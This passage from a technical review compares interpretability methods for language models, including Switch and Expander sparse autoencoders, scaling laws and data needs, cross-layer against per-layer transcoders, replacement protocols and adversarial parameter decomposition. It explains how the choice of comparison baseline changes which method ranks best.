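|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8, residual stream | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8, attention output | 0.154 | 0.197 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8, MLP output | 0.218 | 0.267 | 0.868 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, residual stream | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.991 | 0.989 |

Within one site, the loss increase is proportional to 1 minus loss recovered. Routing therefore multiplies the loss increase by about 2.5 at the attention output and 1.5 at the MLP output, but changes it only slightly on the residual stream.

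Mudide and colleagues suspected that experts duplicate each other's latents, since concepts don't divide into groups that never occur together. In the equal-width Switch SAEs, 5 to 10 percent of latents had a near-duplicate, meaning another latent whose output direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with their own. The TopK SAEs had essentially none. Duplication was less common at higher L0. Mudide and colleagues did not publish this count for the equal-compute SAEs, but even if 10 percent of those latents were redundant, a Switch SAE with eight experts would still have about seven times as many distinct latents as the TopK SAE.

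Duplicates may also have affected interpretability. At equal compute, the latents were about as interpretable as TopK latents. At equal width, the judge correctly identified more of the passages where a latent was active, but it also more often predicted that a latent was active when it wasn't. Mudide and colleagues think this happens because the duplicated latents tend to be active often.

### Expander SAEs and equal parameters

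*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reduces the number of parameters without reducing the width. In an Expander SAE, each latent's output direction is nonzero in only *q* of the *d* dimensions, which are chosen at random and fixed before training. The encoder reuses the decoder's weights. With *M* latents, the decoder has *qM* learned values instead of *dM*. For Pythia-70M, with 512 dimensions, 4,096 latents and *q* = 7, that is 73 times fewer.

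A dense SAE with the same number of decoder values would have *qM/d* latents. In this example that is 56, fewer than the 64 it is supposed to activate on every token. Mendoza-Smith leaves such cases out and argues that less extreme ones also change the problem being solved. When a dictionary has more latents than the activation has dimensions, many combinations of latents can produce the same activation, and only the assumption of sparsity can single one out. When it has fewer, the output directions can all be linearly independent, in which case linear algebra alone determines the latents' values.

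On Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, which have 2,048 dimensions, the Expander SAEs had 16,384 latents and the matched dense SAEs had 240 or 816. With 64 active latents, a dense SAE with 240 latents uses 27 percent of its dictionary on each token, so it is not very sparse. The table gives loss recovered at layer 12.

| Model | *q* | Expander, encoder | Dense, encoder | Expander, slow search | Dense, slow search |
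|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30 | 0.894 | 0.906 | 0.914 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 102 | 0.919 | 0.945 | 0.933 | 0.952 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30 | 0.707 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 102 | 0.758 | 0.873 | 0.798 | 0.880 |

On Pythia-70M, the Expander SAE beat the matched dense SAE by 0.10 to 0.21. On the two larger models, the dense SAE did better when both used their trained encoders. Mendoza-Smith attributes most of this reversal to the encoder. The last two columns show results with the encoder replaced by orthogonal matching pursuit, a search that repeatedly adds the latent that best fits the remaining error and then recomputes all the activation values. With *q* = 30, the search nearly closes the gap on Llama and reverses it on Qwen. But with *q* = 102, about 70 percent of the gap remains on both models, so the encoder explains only a small part of it there. The search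 is also about 140 times slower, at 13,000 tokens per second against 1.8 million.

The argument against matching parameters is right if the goal is to find many concepts, since 240 latents can represent at most 240 concepts. If the goal is to store an accurate reconstruction in little space, it makes sense to compare methods at equal parameters, and the narrow dense SAE usually does better on the larger models.

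Another option is to hold width and L0 equal and report how much accuracy falls with each reduction in parameters. On Qwen with *q* = 7, the Expander SAE has 293 times fewer decoder values than the full dense SAE. It keeps 84 percent of the dense SAE's loss recovered (0.828 against 0.983), but its loss increase is ten times as large.

### Sparse coding and compute per use

An SAE's encoder computes all the activation values in one pass, while sparse coding searches for the best values separately for each input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-pass encoder can't always match this search.

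Suppose there are *M* true directions in *d* dimensions, with *M* larger than *d*, and any one or two can be present at once. For exact recovery, when direction 1 is present alone, the encoder's raw value for latent 1 must be correct and its raw value for latent 2 must be zero or negative. The same holds with the two swapped. Without bias terms, the raw values for both directions together are the sums of those for each alone, so latent 1 has the correct value only if direction 2 contributes exactly zero to it. Applying this to every pair shows that the raw values for the *M* single-direction inputs form a diagonal matrix of rank *M*. But the activations have only *d* dimensions, so the rank can't exceed *d*, and exact recovery is impossible. The theorem requires exact recovery of every possible combination, so it doesn't show how large the errors are on typical text.

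O'Neill and colleagues also trained three encoders at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents, on 406 million tokens. The second encoder has a hidden layer of 8,448 units. Sparse coding takes 100 search steps per batch. The interpretability score is the median F1 over 500 latents. F1 combines the share of active examples that the judge finds with how often it is right when it predicts activity. The last column comes from the paper's formulas for counting operations.

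| Encoder | FVU | L0 | Dead latents | Median F1 | Compute per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 | 1 |
| With a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 | about 6 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 | about 100 |

The encoder with a hidden layer has lower error, lower L0 and much better interpretability than the standard SAE, but it also has about six times as many parameters. A standard SAE with the same compute per use could have about 105,000 latents. Comparing the encoder with that SAE would test whether the hidden layer is a better use of compute than extra width.

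The sparse coding result is harder to judge because its L0 is about half as large. If the standard SAE's error were proportional to $s^{-1/4}$, where *s* is L0, it would be about 0.072 at an L0 of 18.6, almost the same as for sparse coding. If it were proportional to $s^{-1/2}$, it would be about 0.085, and sparse coding would be clearly better. The L0 of 18.6 also depends on counting values below 0.00001 as zero, since none were exactly zero. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimize their sparse coding for an experiment of this size. On small synthetic problems with known true values, sparse coding recovered those values better than the standard encoder in nearly every setting. The GPT-2 experiment doesn't show that a hundredfold increase in compute per use gives better latents.

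### Equal training tokens

Training on equal numbers of tokens tends to favor narrow SAEs. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly in proportion to $M^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 Small and $M^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. An SAE with 65,536 latents would need about five times as many tokens as one with 4,096. SAEBench trains SAEs of every width on the same number of tokens rather than with equal compute, so its widest SAEs may be further from convergence than its narrower ones.

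The number of tokens can mean either the total used in training or the number of distinct activations, because training can use the same activation repeatedly. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) varied the two separately in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, training BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 32 at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the lowest FVU for each width and total number of training tokens.

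| Total training tokens | 16k latents | 32k latents | 64k latents | 128k latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.361 | 0.339 | 0.335 | 0.327 |
| 640 million | 0.348 | 0.320 | 0.301 | 0.289 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.347 | 0.319 | 0.297 | 0.280 |

Doubling the width from 32k to 64k lowers FVU by 0.022 with 1.28 billion tokens, but by only 0.004 with 128 million. A researcher who tested only the smaller number of tokens might conclude that the extra latents are a waste.

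Repeating activations worked nearly as well as using new ones if there were enough distinct activations. At 1.28 billion total tokens, the four widths, from narrowest to widest, needed at least 20, 40, 80 and 160 million distinct activations to come within 0.005 of the best result, so the requirement doubled each time the width did. If researchers train all four SAEs on the same 40 million activations, only the two narrower ones have enough data. In the most extreme case, with 1 million distinct activations repeated 128 times, the 64k SAE was slightly worse than the 32k one (0.414 against 0.413), though that difference is too small to rely on.

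Too little data may also have affected the Expander results. Mendoza-Smith's main experiments used only 200,000 distinct activations, and a shortage of data should hurt a wide Expander SAE more than a dense SAE with a few hundred latents.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether more data changes what an SAE does and which latents it learns. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Even with little data, reconstruction was close to the reference. For BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and a target L0 of 80 on Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered was 0.979 at 5 million tokens, 0.985 at 50 million and 0.987 at 500 million. The loss increase was still about 60 percent larger at 5 million tokens than at 500 million. Automated interpretability scores did not improve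 steadily, at 0.815, 0.835 and 0.821 for the same three token counts.

The latents changed much more. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with one in the reference SAE, once by encoder direction and once by output direction. A latent has a consistent counterpart if it is paired with the same reference latent both times. It is a strict match if both cosine similarities also exceed 0.7.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: counterpart | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: counterpart | ReLU: strict match |
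|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

An SAE trained on 50 million tokens can reconstruct almost as well as the reference even though most of its latents fail the strict test. Studying individual latents therefore requires far more training data than getting a good reconstruction.

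The percentages are hard to judge on their own, because two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens with different random seeds would not match completely either. They may also be too high, because the SAEs probably started from the same random values, which would make them more alike than independently trained ones. In two of the three example pairs the paper describes, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely by chance.

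The study may also not isolate the effect of data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected activation once. With their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true. If the smaller runs had fewer steps, some of the difference between latents may come from less training rather than less data.

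Their comparison of two ways to choose training data shows that equal tokens can also leave L0 unequal. One picks activations at random, and the other picks activations that are far apart. The second gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79 percent of comparisons across all models and designs, but it usually gave sparser SAEs too. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B trained on 50 million tokens, it scored higher at 9 of 12 penalty settings. Most of this apparent advantage comes from sparsity, because when we interpolate between the published results to compare the methods at equal L0, the second scores higher at only 4 of the 10 L0 values that both cover.

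### Scaling laws and rankings that change with the budget

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the normalized squared error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4, trained to convergence with *n* latents of which *k* are active:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

For a fixed *k*, the first term shrinks with the SAE's width *n* in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k$. The second term does not depend on width, so the total cannot fall below it at that *k*. The exponent $\alpha$ is about 0.16 at *k* = 32 and 0.22 at *k* = 128, so extra width reduces the first term by a larger proportion when more latents are active.

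This is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a researcher can choose between an SAE with 128 active latents and one that is four times as wide but has only 32 active. The formula gives these errors:

| Narrower SAE, *k* = 128 | Wider SAE, *k* = 32 | Lower error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 latents: 0.575 | 8,192 latents: 0.544 | Wider |
| 32,768 latents: 0.393 | 131,072 latents: 0.419 | Narrower |

The ratio of widths and both values of *k* are the same in the two rows, and only the overall size has changed.

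The ranking of two training methods can reverse for the same reason if their errors fall at different rates. Suppose method A has 5 percent lower error than method B at 16,384 latents, but A's error falls with the number of latents $n$ as $n^{-0.16}$ and B's as $n^{-0.18}$. Ignoring any error floor, B's error matches A's at about 213,000 latents and is lower beyond that. Gao and colleagues found that, at an L0 of 128, error fell faster with width for TopK than for ReLU SAEs. TopK already had lower error, so its lead grew with width. A small experiment would have ranked the two methods correctly but underestimated TopK's advantage at larger widths.

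The laws also help interpret the Switch results. With the best width for each amount of compute *C*, expressed as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute, the error was about $0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$. Ten times as much compute lowers the second term by only 18 percent. If GPT-2 Small behaves similarly, reaching the same error with a tenth of the compute is the same improvement as reaching a somewhat lower error with equal compute, though the first description sounds much more impressive.

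Near-duplicate latents probably explain little of the Switch SAEs' extra error at equal width. At *k* = 64, losing a tenth of the latents raises the first term by about 2 percent, although this estimate uses an exponent from a different model. The Switch SAEs' FVU was about 15 percent higher on Gemma's residual stream and 28 percent higher on GPT-2's attention output. Restricting each token to a single expert is a more likely cause of the extra error.

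Koriagin and colleagues fitted a newer law that includes the amount of data. It replaces the number of training tokens with an effective number that gives repeated activations less weight, and the benefit of repetition fades sooner in wider SAEs. The law's predictions of variance explained are typically off by 0.0048, more than the 0.004 gain from doubling the width at the smallest budget, so it is too imprecise for close comparisons. They also trained a JumpReLU SAE that explained 76 percent of the variance, compared with 68 percent for a BatchTopK SAE. They rightly decline to rank the two, because the JumpReLU SAE had an L0 of about 100 and the BatchTopK SAE had an L0 of 32.

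Gao and colleagues derived their formula from a single layer. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar law separately to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 public Gemma Scope SAEs. The benefit of extra width varied between layers, and measures of the activations' geometry, such as how many dimensions they locally occupy, predicted that benefit better than depth alone. At most layers, the public SAEs come in only two widths, so Zaher and colleagues could estimate how fast error falls between those widths but not the level it approaches as width grows.

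## Which layer is tested, and whether layers are replaced together

Training a dictionary for every layer of a model takes far more compute than training one, so researchers often test a new method at a single layer. The ranking of methods at that layer may not hold at others. Researchers who do train dictionaries for all layers can test each one separately or replace every layer's activations with their reconstructions at the same time, and this choice can also change the ranking.

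### How difficulty varies with depth

The cross-layer transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base show how much layers differ. One of their four designs, Per-Layer TopK, activates exactly 10 latents at each of the 36 layers. It is a cross-layer transcoder because its latents write to all later layers, so I call it fixed TopK to avoid confusion with per-layer transcoders.

With this fixed budget, FVU is about 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers, rises above 40 percent in layers 15 to 19, and falls below 4 percent in the last layer. The same number of latents therefore leaves at least ten times as much variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19 as in the last layer. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for cross-layer transcoders trained on CLIP's 12-layer image encoder.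 With 128 active latents per layer, FVU was at most 4 percent in the first and last layers and peaked at about 14 percent around two thirds of the way through.

Zhuo and colleagues designed Cross-Layer TopK to exploit these differences between layers by pooling the budget of 360 latents across them. Between layers 5 and 27, the number of latents a layer receives correlates at 0.85 with its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) under the fixed budget. Pooling lowers the average FVU from 27.64 to 27.07 percent, but the effect varies by layer.

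| Layers | FVU with 10 latents per layer | Change in FVU with a pooled budget |
|---|---|---|
| First few | about 5–12% | 2.0 points lower at layer 1 |
| 15 to 19 | over 40% | 1.3 to 1.6 points lower |
| 28 to 35 | roughly 25% | up to 2.2 points higher, at layer 35 |
| 36 | under 4% | higher |

Pooling improves 27 layers and makes the last nine worse. A researcher who tested only layer 1 would conclude that pooling helps, and one who tested only layer 35 would conclude that it hurts. The effect at each of these two layers is more than three times the size of the average gain of 0.57 points.

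At layer 35, the pooled budget does worse than the fixed budget despite using slightly more active latents, so a shortage of latents in total can't explain the result. With the fixed budget, the reconstruction uses 350 active latents, 10 from each layer up to that point. With the pooled budget, it uses about 359, because layer 36 receives only 0.90 of the 360. The pooled version probably does worse because fewer of its latents read from layer 35 or the layers just before it.

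The average over layers is a better summary than any single layer, but it gives every layer equal weight, whether or not an error there affects the model's predictions. If the last nine layers mattered much more than the others, pooling could lower the average FVU and still make the predictions worse.

Some methods select the layer automatically, which makes a fair baseline harder to find. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on activations from layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using for each token the layer that most influenced the next prediction. They compared it with ordinary SAEs trained only at layer 11. With 64 active latents, their SAE lowered the model's loss by 0.20, while a TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. But the TopK SAE had about half the normalized squared error (0.13 against 0.24) and produced predictions much closer to the original model's.

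The choice of layer alone doesn't explain the lower loss. When Zeng and colleagues applied the same selection rule to SAEs trained separately at each layer, the loss did not fall below the original model's. They describe their result as the first in SAE research where a reconstruction gives a lower loss than the original activations, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already found one in Gemma-7B's attention outputs. In both cases, the lower loss means the reconstruction changed the model's behavior, which is a drawback if the aim is to explain the original model.

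### Dominated runs and undecided pairs

Zhuo and colleagues also compared how well their transcoders support circuit tracing, the attempt to follow a computation from latent to latent. They used two scores introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Both scores start from a graph of the model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the predicted token, and error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct at each layer and position. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another.

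To compute the scores, researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If *A* is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the predicted token that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the prediction.

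| Design | L0 | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Fixed TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Pooled TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Pooled BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |

Pooled TopK outperforms JumpReLU on both graph scores and on FVU. Its FVU is lower in all 36 layers, so testing any single layer would give the same FVU ranking. Matching L0 exactly would widen the FVU gap. Zhuo and colleagues found that the FVU of pooled TopK is proportional to $k^{-0.13}$, where *k* is the average budget per layer. At an L0 of 452, it would be about 26.3 percent.

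The same scaling law gives a rough estimate for the undecided pair, fixed TopK and BatchTopK. If the law also holds for fixed TopK, fixed TopK would have an FVU of about 28.4 percent at an L0 of 289, slightly better than BatchTopK's 29.04. BatchTopK does better on the replacement scores, where it matches fixed TopK with a fifth fewer latents. Running fixed TopK with eight latents per layer, or 288 in total, would largely settle which design is better on each measure.

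Fixed TopK dominates JumpReLU on FVU, but the comparison on replacement score is undecided. JumpReLU scores higher, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its 92 extra latents.

Even the clear case compares particular training runs, and the JumpReLU run, with 41 percent of its latents dead, may fall well short of that design's frontier. In 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath published joint results from researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, who compared several designs on GPT-2. JumpReLU gave the best cross-layer transcoders at the sparsity levels they tested, although it needed more tuning than TopK. Zhuo and colleagues had used a different sparsity penalty and a much larger model, and either difference could explain the change in ranking.

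### Cross-layer against per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer with per-layer transcoders on an 18-layer language model. They held the total number of latents equal, at 10 million each, and found that cross-layer transcoders gave better reconstructions, more interpretable latents and more complete graphs. The table shows the graphs they chose as examples, with the path length taken from one prompt and the two scores from another.

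| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from prompt to prediction | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The replacement scores differ widely even though the completeness scores are almost equal, and path length can explain nearly all of the difference. If a share $c$ of each node's input comes from nodes other than error nodes, about $c^n$ of the weight on $n$-step paths avoids error nodes. This gives $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ for the cross-layer transcoder and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$ for the per-layer one, close to the actual scores. The calculation is rough because it combines two prompts, but it suggests that the cross-layer transcoder's advantage comes mainly from having fewer steps and hardly at all from explaining each step better.

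Whether that is a real advantage depends on whether the model itself takes fewer steps. On a prompt that asks for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph merged them into latents at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read if the seven latents only repeat the same information. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other across layers, which the cross-layer graph did not show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, if this interaction exists in the model, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents the mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found the same kind of shortcut in a toy model whose computation was known.

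Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by changing an activation in both the original model and the version built from transcoders, then comparing the effects on later layers. The effects in the two models agreed in direction about equally well for per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Per-layer transcoders predicted the effect one layer later more accurately, but the errors of the largest ones grew slightly faster over several layers. Cross-layer transcoders did not have the large advantage in these tests that they have in replacement score.

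When the number of latents is equal, the cross-layer transcoder is also larger than the per-layer transcoders. It covers 17 layers, because the model's first layer has no MLP, so each latent has an average of nine output directions. With the input direction included, a cross-layer latent has on average five times as many parameters as a per-layer latent. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared the two with equal training compute as well. Cross-layer transcoders were then better on some measures and comparable on others, a weaker result than with equal numbers of latents.

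Lindsey and colleagues found that, on GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders still generally had higher replacement scores at a given sparsity than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters. They described per-layer transcoders as worse but "not dramatically worse". Since the replacement score rewards short paths, the result is better evidence that cross-layer transcoders are useful for getting compact graphs than that they are faithful.

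Other experiments by Lindsey and colleagues show that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better replacement score. Adding the skip path of Paulo and colleagues to per-layer transcoders lowered reconstruction error on GPT-2, but usually lowered the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the skip path passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything the skip path carries can help reduce squared error, but only the part that comes from earlier latents can raise the replacement score.

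They also fine-tuned skip transcoders on the model's output, with all layers replaced at once. Whether this helped depends on the measure. The KL divergence from the original predictions improved substantially, from 0.33 to 0.20, while average FVU barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.23, and the replacement score got slightly worse, from 0.723 to 0.705.

The number of layers replaced can also reverse the ranking. Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs in CLIP's image encoder with either per-layer or cross-layer transcoders, both with 128 active latents per layer, and measured how accurately the model classified images. They always replaced a block of layers ending at the last one, and each reconstruction became part of the next layer's input. The table gives accuracy in percent, with layers numbered from 0 to 11.

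| Layers replaced | CIFAR-100: per-layer | CIFAR-100: cross-layer | COCO: per-layer | COCO: cross-layer | ImageNet-100: per-layer | ImageNet-100: cross-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 61.65 | 43.12 | 43.12 | 80.42 | 80.42 |
| 10 to 11 | 61.48 | 61.20 | 43.00 | 43.10 | 80.74 | 80.58 |
| 7 to 11 | 61.10 | 62.08 | 42.96 | 43.10 | 80.02 | 80.44 |
| 3 to 11 | 56.16 | 54.84 | 41.14 | 41.34 | 76.54 | 75.36 |
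| 0 to 11 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 39.54 | 39.12 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

Cross-layer transcoders do better than per-layer transcoders on all three datasets when the last five layers are replaced, but worse on all three when all twelve are replaced. Several of the gaps are only a few tenths of a point and could be chance. The 2.8-point lead of per-layer transcoders on CIFAR-100 is harder to attribute to chance, and they have fewer parameters. One possible reason cross-layer transcoders do worse with all twelve layers replaced is that each latent writes to every later layer, so if an early error activates the wrong latent, the mistake directly enters many reconstructions.

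The result also depends on which tokens have their MLP outputs replaced. CLIP splits an image into patches and adds one extra token that collects information for the classification. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced MLP outputs only for that token, cross-layer transcoders did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, though never by more than half a point. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of fidelity, because a faithful replacement should reproduce the original model's mistakes. The cross-layer score on CIFAR-100 is 62.08, higher than the original model's 61.65, so the replacement must have changed some of the model's answers.

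### Three replacement protocols

A replacement protocol specifies which layers use reconstructions and what input each transcoder receives. Let $x_l$ be the input to the MLP at layer *l* in the original model, and $\tilde{x}_l$ the input after reconstructions have changed the earlier layers. If $T_l$ is the transcoder for that layer, there are three common protocols:

- **Single-layer:** replace one MLP with $T_l(x_l)$, leave the others alone, and average the results over layers.
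- **Clean-input:** replace every MLP, but give each transcoder the original input, so that layer *l* outputs $T_l(x_l)$.
- **Error-propagating:** replace every MLP and give each transcoder the changed input, so that layer *l* outputs $T_l(\tilde{x}_l)$.

Only the error-propagating protocol gives a model that can run without the original MLPs. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model this way, it chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. For circuit tracing, they add the missing error back at every layer, so the output matches the original model's exactly for that prompt. A graph can therefore have a high replacement score even if the transcoders would perform poorly without this correction.

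To see why the protocol matters, suppose a model has two MLPs, each of which outputs a copy of its input. The residual stream starts at 1, and each MLP doubles it, first to 2 and then to 4. The first transcoder outputs 0.8 instead of 1, so the stream reaches only 1.8. The second transcoder multiplies its input by *s*, and a faithful copy of the MLP would have *s* = 1. The table gives the final value, which should be 4.

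| Second transcoder | Error-propagating | Clean-input | Only the second MLP replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, *s* = 1 | 3.60 | 3.80 | 4.00 |
| Trained with clean inputs, *s* = 1.1 | 3.78 | 4.00 | 4.20 |
| Trained with errors propagating, *s* = 1.22 | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.44 |

When the second transcoder is trained on the final output, it learns to compensate for the first transcoder's error. It then gives the right answer only under the protocol used in training. The faithful transcoder does worse in both comparisons where the first MLP is also replaced. Its results also differ between protocols, because the first transcoder's error affects them differently in each.

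### Parameter decomposition against transcoders

The most detailed comparison of these protocols comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the study that split a four-layer language model's 24 weight matrices into rank-one pieces. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), learns pieces that add up to each matrix *W* apart from a small remainder Δ:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta .$$

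Here $v_c$ is a piece's input direction and $u_c$ is its output direction. A second network estimates each piece's importance on each token as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a mask $m_c$, which can take any value from $g_c$ to 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while a piece with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between.

The model's predictions should stay the same under every allowed set of masks. Nobody can test every set, so VPD draws some at random and searches for others that damage the predictions as much as possible. Penalties on the importance values keep the number of needed pieces small. Testing many sets of masks is stricter than only requiring the output to stay the same when all unneeded pieces are off. For example, two pieces that cancel each other out could be removed together without any effect, but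 VPD has to mark them as important if removing only one would change the output.

Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 remained in use after training. The average number of pieces active on a token also varies by layer, from 18.9 in the second to 92.0 in the last.

In the first comparison, the researchers replaced all four MLPs at once and measured the increase in loss. They compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer BatchTopK transcoders. Because a VPD piece is a different kind of unit from a latent, they measured sparsity in three ways: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, and active parameters. VPD Pareto-dominated both kinds of transcoder on all three measures.

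The result depended on the training objective. VPD learns to preserve the model's final predictions, whereas these transcoders learned to reconstruct each MLP's output. As with end-to-end SAEs, a method trained on the quantity being compared has an advantage. The researchers recognized this, and when they trained new transcoders on the same KL divergence as VPD, with 8, 16 or 32 active latents per layer, VPD no longer dominated.

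The table gives the loss increases for per-layer transcoders and VPD. Where only the best result is available, it says "as low as".

| Method | Protocol in training | Error-propagating test | Clean-input test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | Error-propagating | as low as 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Per-layer transcoder | Clean-input | 2.9–3.5 | as low as 0.18 |
| VPD | Random and adversarial masks | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

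Under the clean-input protocol, the best transcoder increases loss about half as much as VPD does. When errors propagate, transcoders trained with clean inputs do at least seven times as much damage as VPD. A researcher could therefore make either method look better by choosing the protocol. Results for cross-layer transcoders also depended on the protocol.

The researchers also trained per-layer transcoders one layer at a time. Inserting one of these raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, and inserting all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. They never did as well as the transcoders specialized for a given test, but they avoided the worst failures.

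Training transcoders on predictions made them less interpretable. The researchers gave a language model several passages that activate a latent or piece, plus one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD pieces with an importance above 0.1 scored about as well as transcoders trained to reconstruct MLP outputs, and better than transcoders trained on KL divergence, which had caught up with VPD on loss.

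### Whether stability shows faithfulness

The researchers interpret VPD's stable results as a sign of mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that the pieces reflect how the model computes its output. They argue that a perfect copy of each MLP would perform the same under all three protocols, and that transcoders fail when the protocol changes because they have learned to compensate for each other's errors. They attribute VPD's higher loss under some protocols to the lack of such compensation.

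The evidence for compensation in the transcoders is strong. Ordinary errors also accumulate across layers, but the transcoders trained one layer at a time show roughly how much those errors increase the loss, and their increase stayed below 1. The loss increased by 2.9 to 3.5 with the transcoders trained with clean inputs, although they were the most accurate under their own protocol. Accumulated error alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

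The argument for VPD's faithfulness is weaker. Its training partly switches off random groups of pieces in random groups of matrices, which, as the researchers point out, includes patterns similar to both the clean-input and the error-propagating protocol. VPD was therefore trained for both tests, while each transcoder was trained for only one. A fairer control would be a transcoder that switches at random between protocols during training. If it were also stable, the stability would be better evidence about the training than about the kind of decomposition.

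A perfect copy would give equal results under every protocol because its loss increase would always be zero, but an imperfect, faithful copy should not. If small errors in different layers are independent, the loss increases they cause roughly add up, so replacing all four MLPs should raise the loss about four times as much as replacing one, on average. For the transcoders trained one layer at a time, it raises the loss roughly four to five times as much. VPD's loss increase stays between 0.32 and 0.42 even in the single-layer test. Replacing one MLP thus raises the loss almost as much as replacing four, which suggests that errors in different layers partly cancel or overlap. The researchers criticize transcoders for this kind of dependence.

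Another of their results suggests the same thing. When they restricted all 24 matrices, including attention, to the pieces with nonzero importance, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. This increase of 0.23 is smaller than the increase from restricting the MLPs alone, possibly because the pieces adapted to being used together. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two measurements may use different text or settings.

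VPD has one structural advantage in that its pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights and it keeps the model's own nonlinear functions, whereas a transcoder replaces the MLP with a different kind of function. With every piece fully on and the remainder left out, the loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. But this shows only that the full set of pieces reproduces the model. A faithful explanation of a particular prediction also needs the right subset of pieces, and many ways of splitting a matrix add up to the same total.

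Searching harder for damaging masks tests that choice of subset. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8, assuming natural logarithms. Masking some combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore destroy the prediction. The researchers reasonably argue that a faithful decomposition need not survive every combination, but nobody has established how much robustness is enough.

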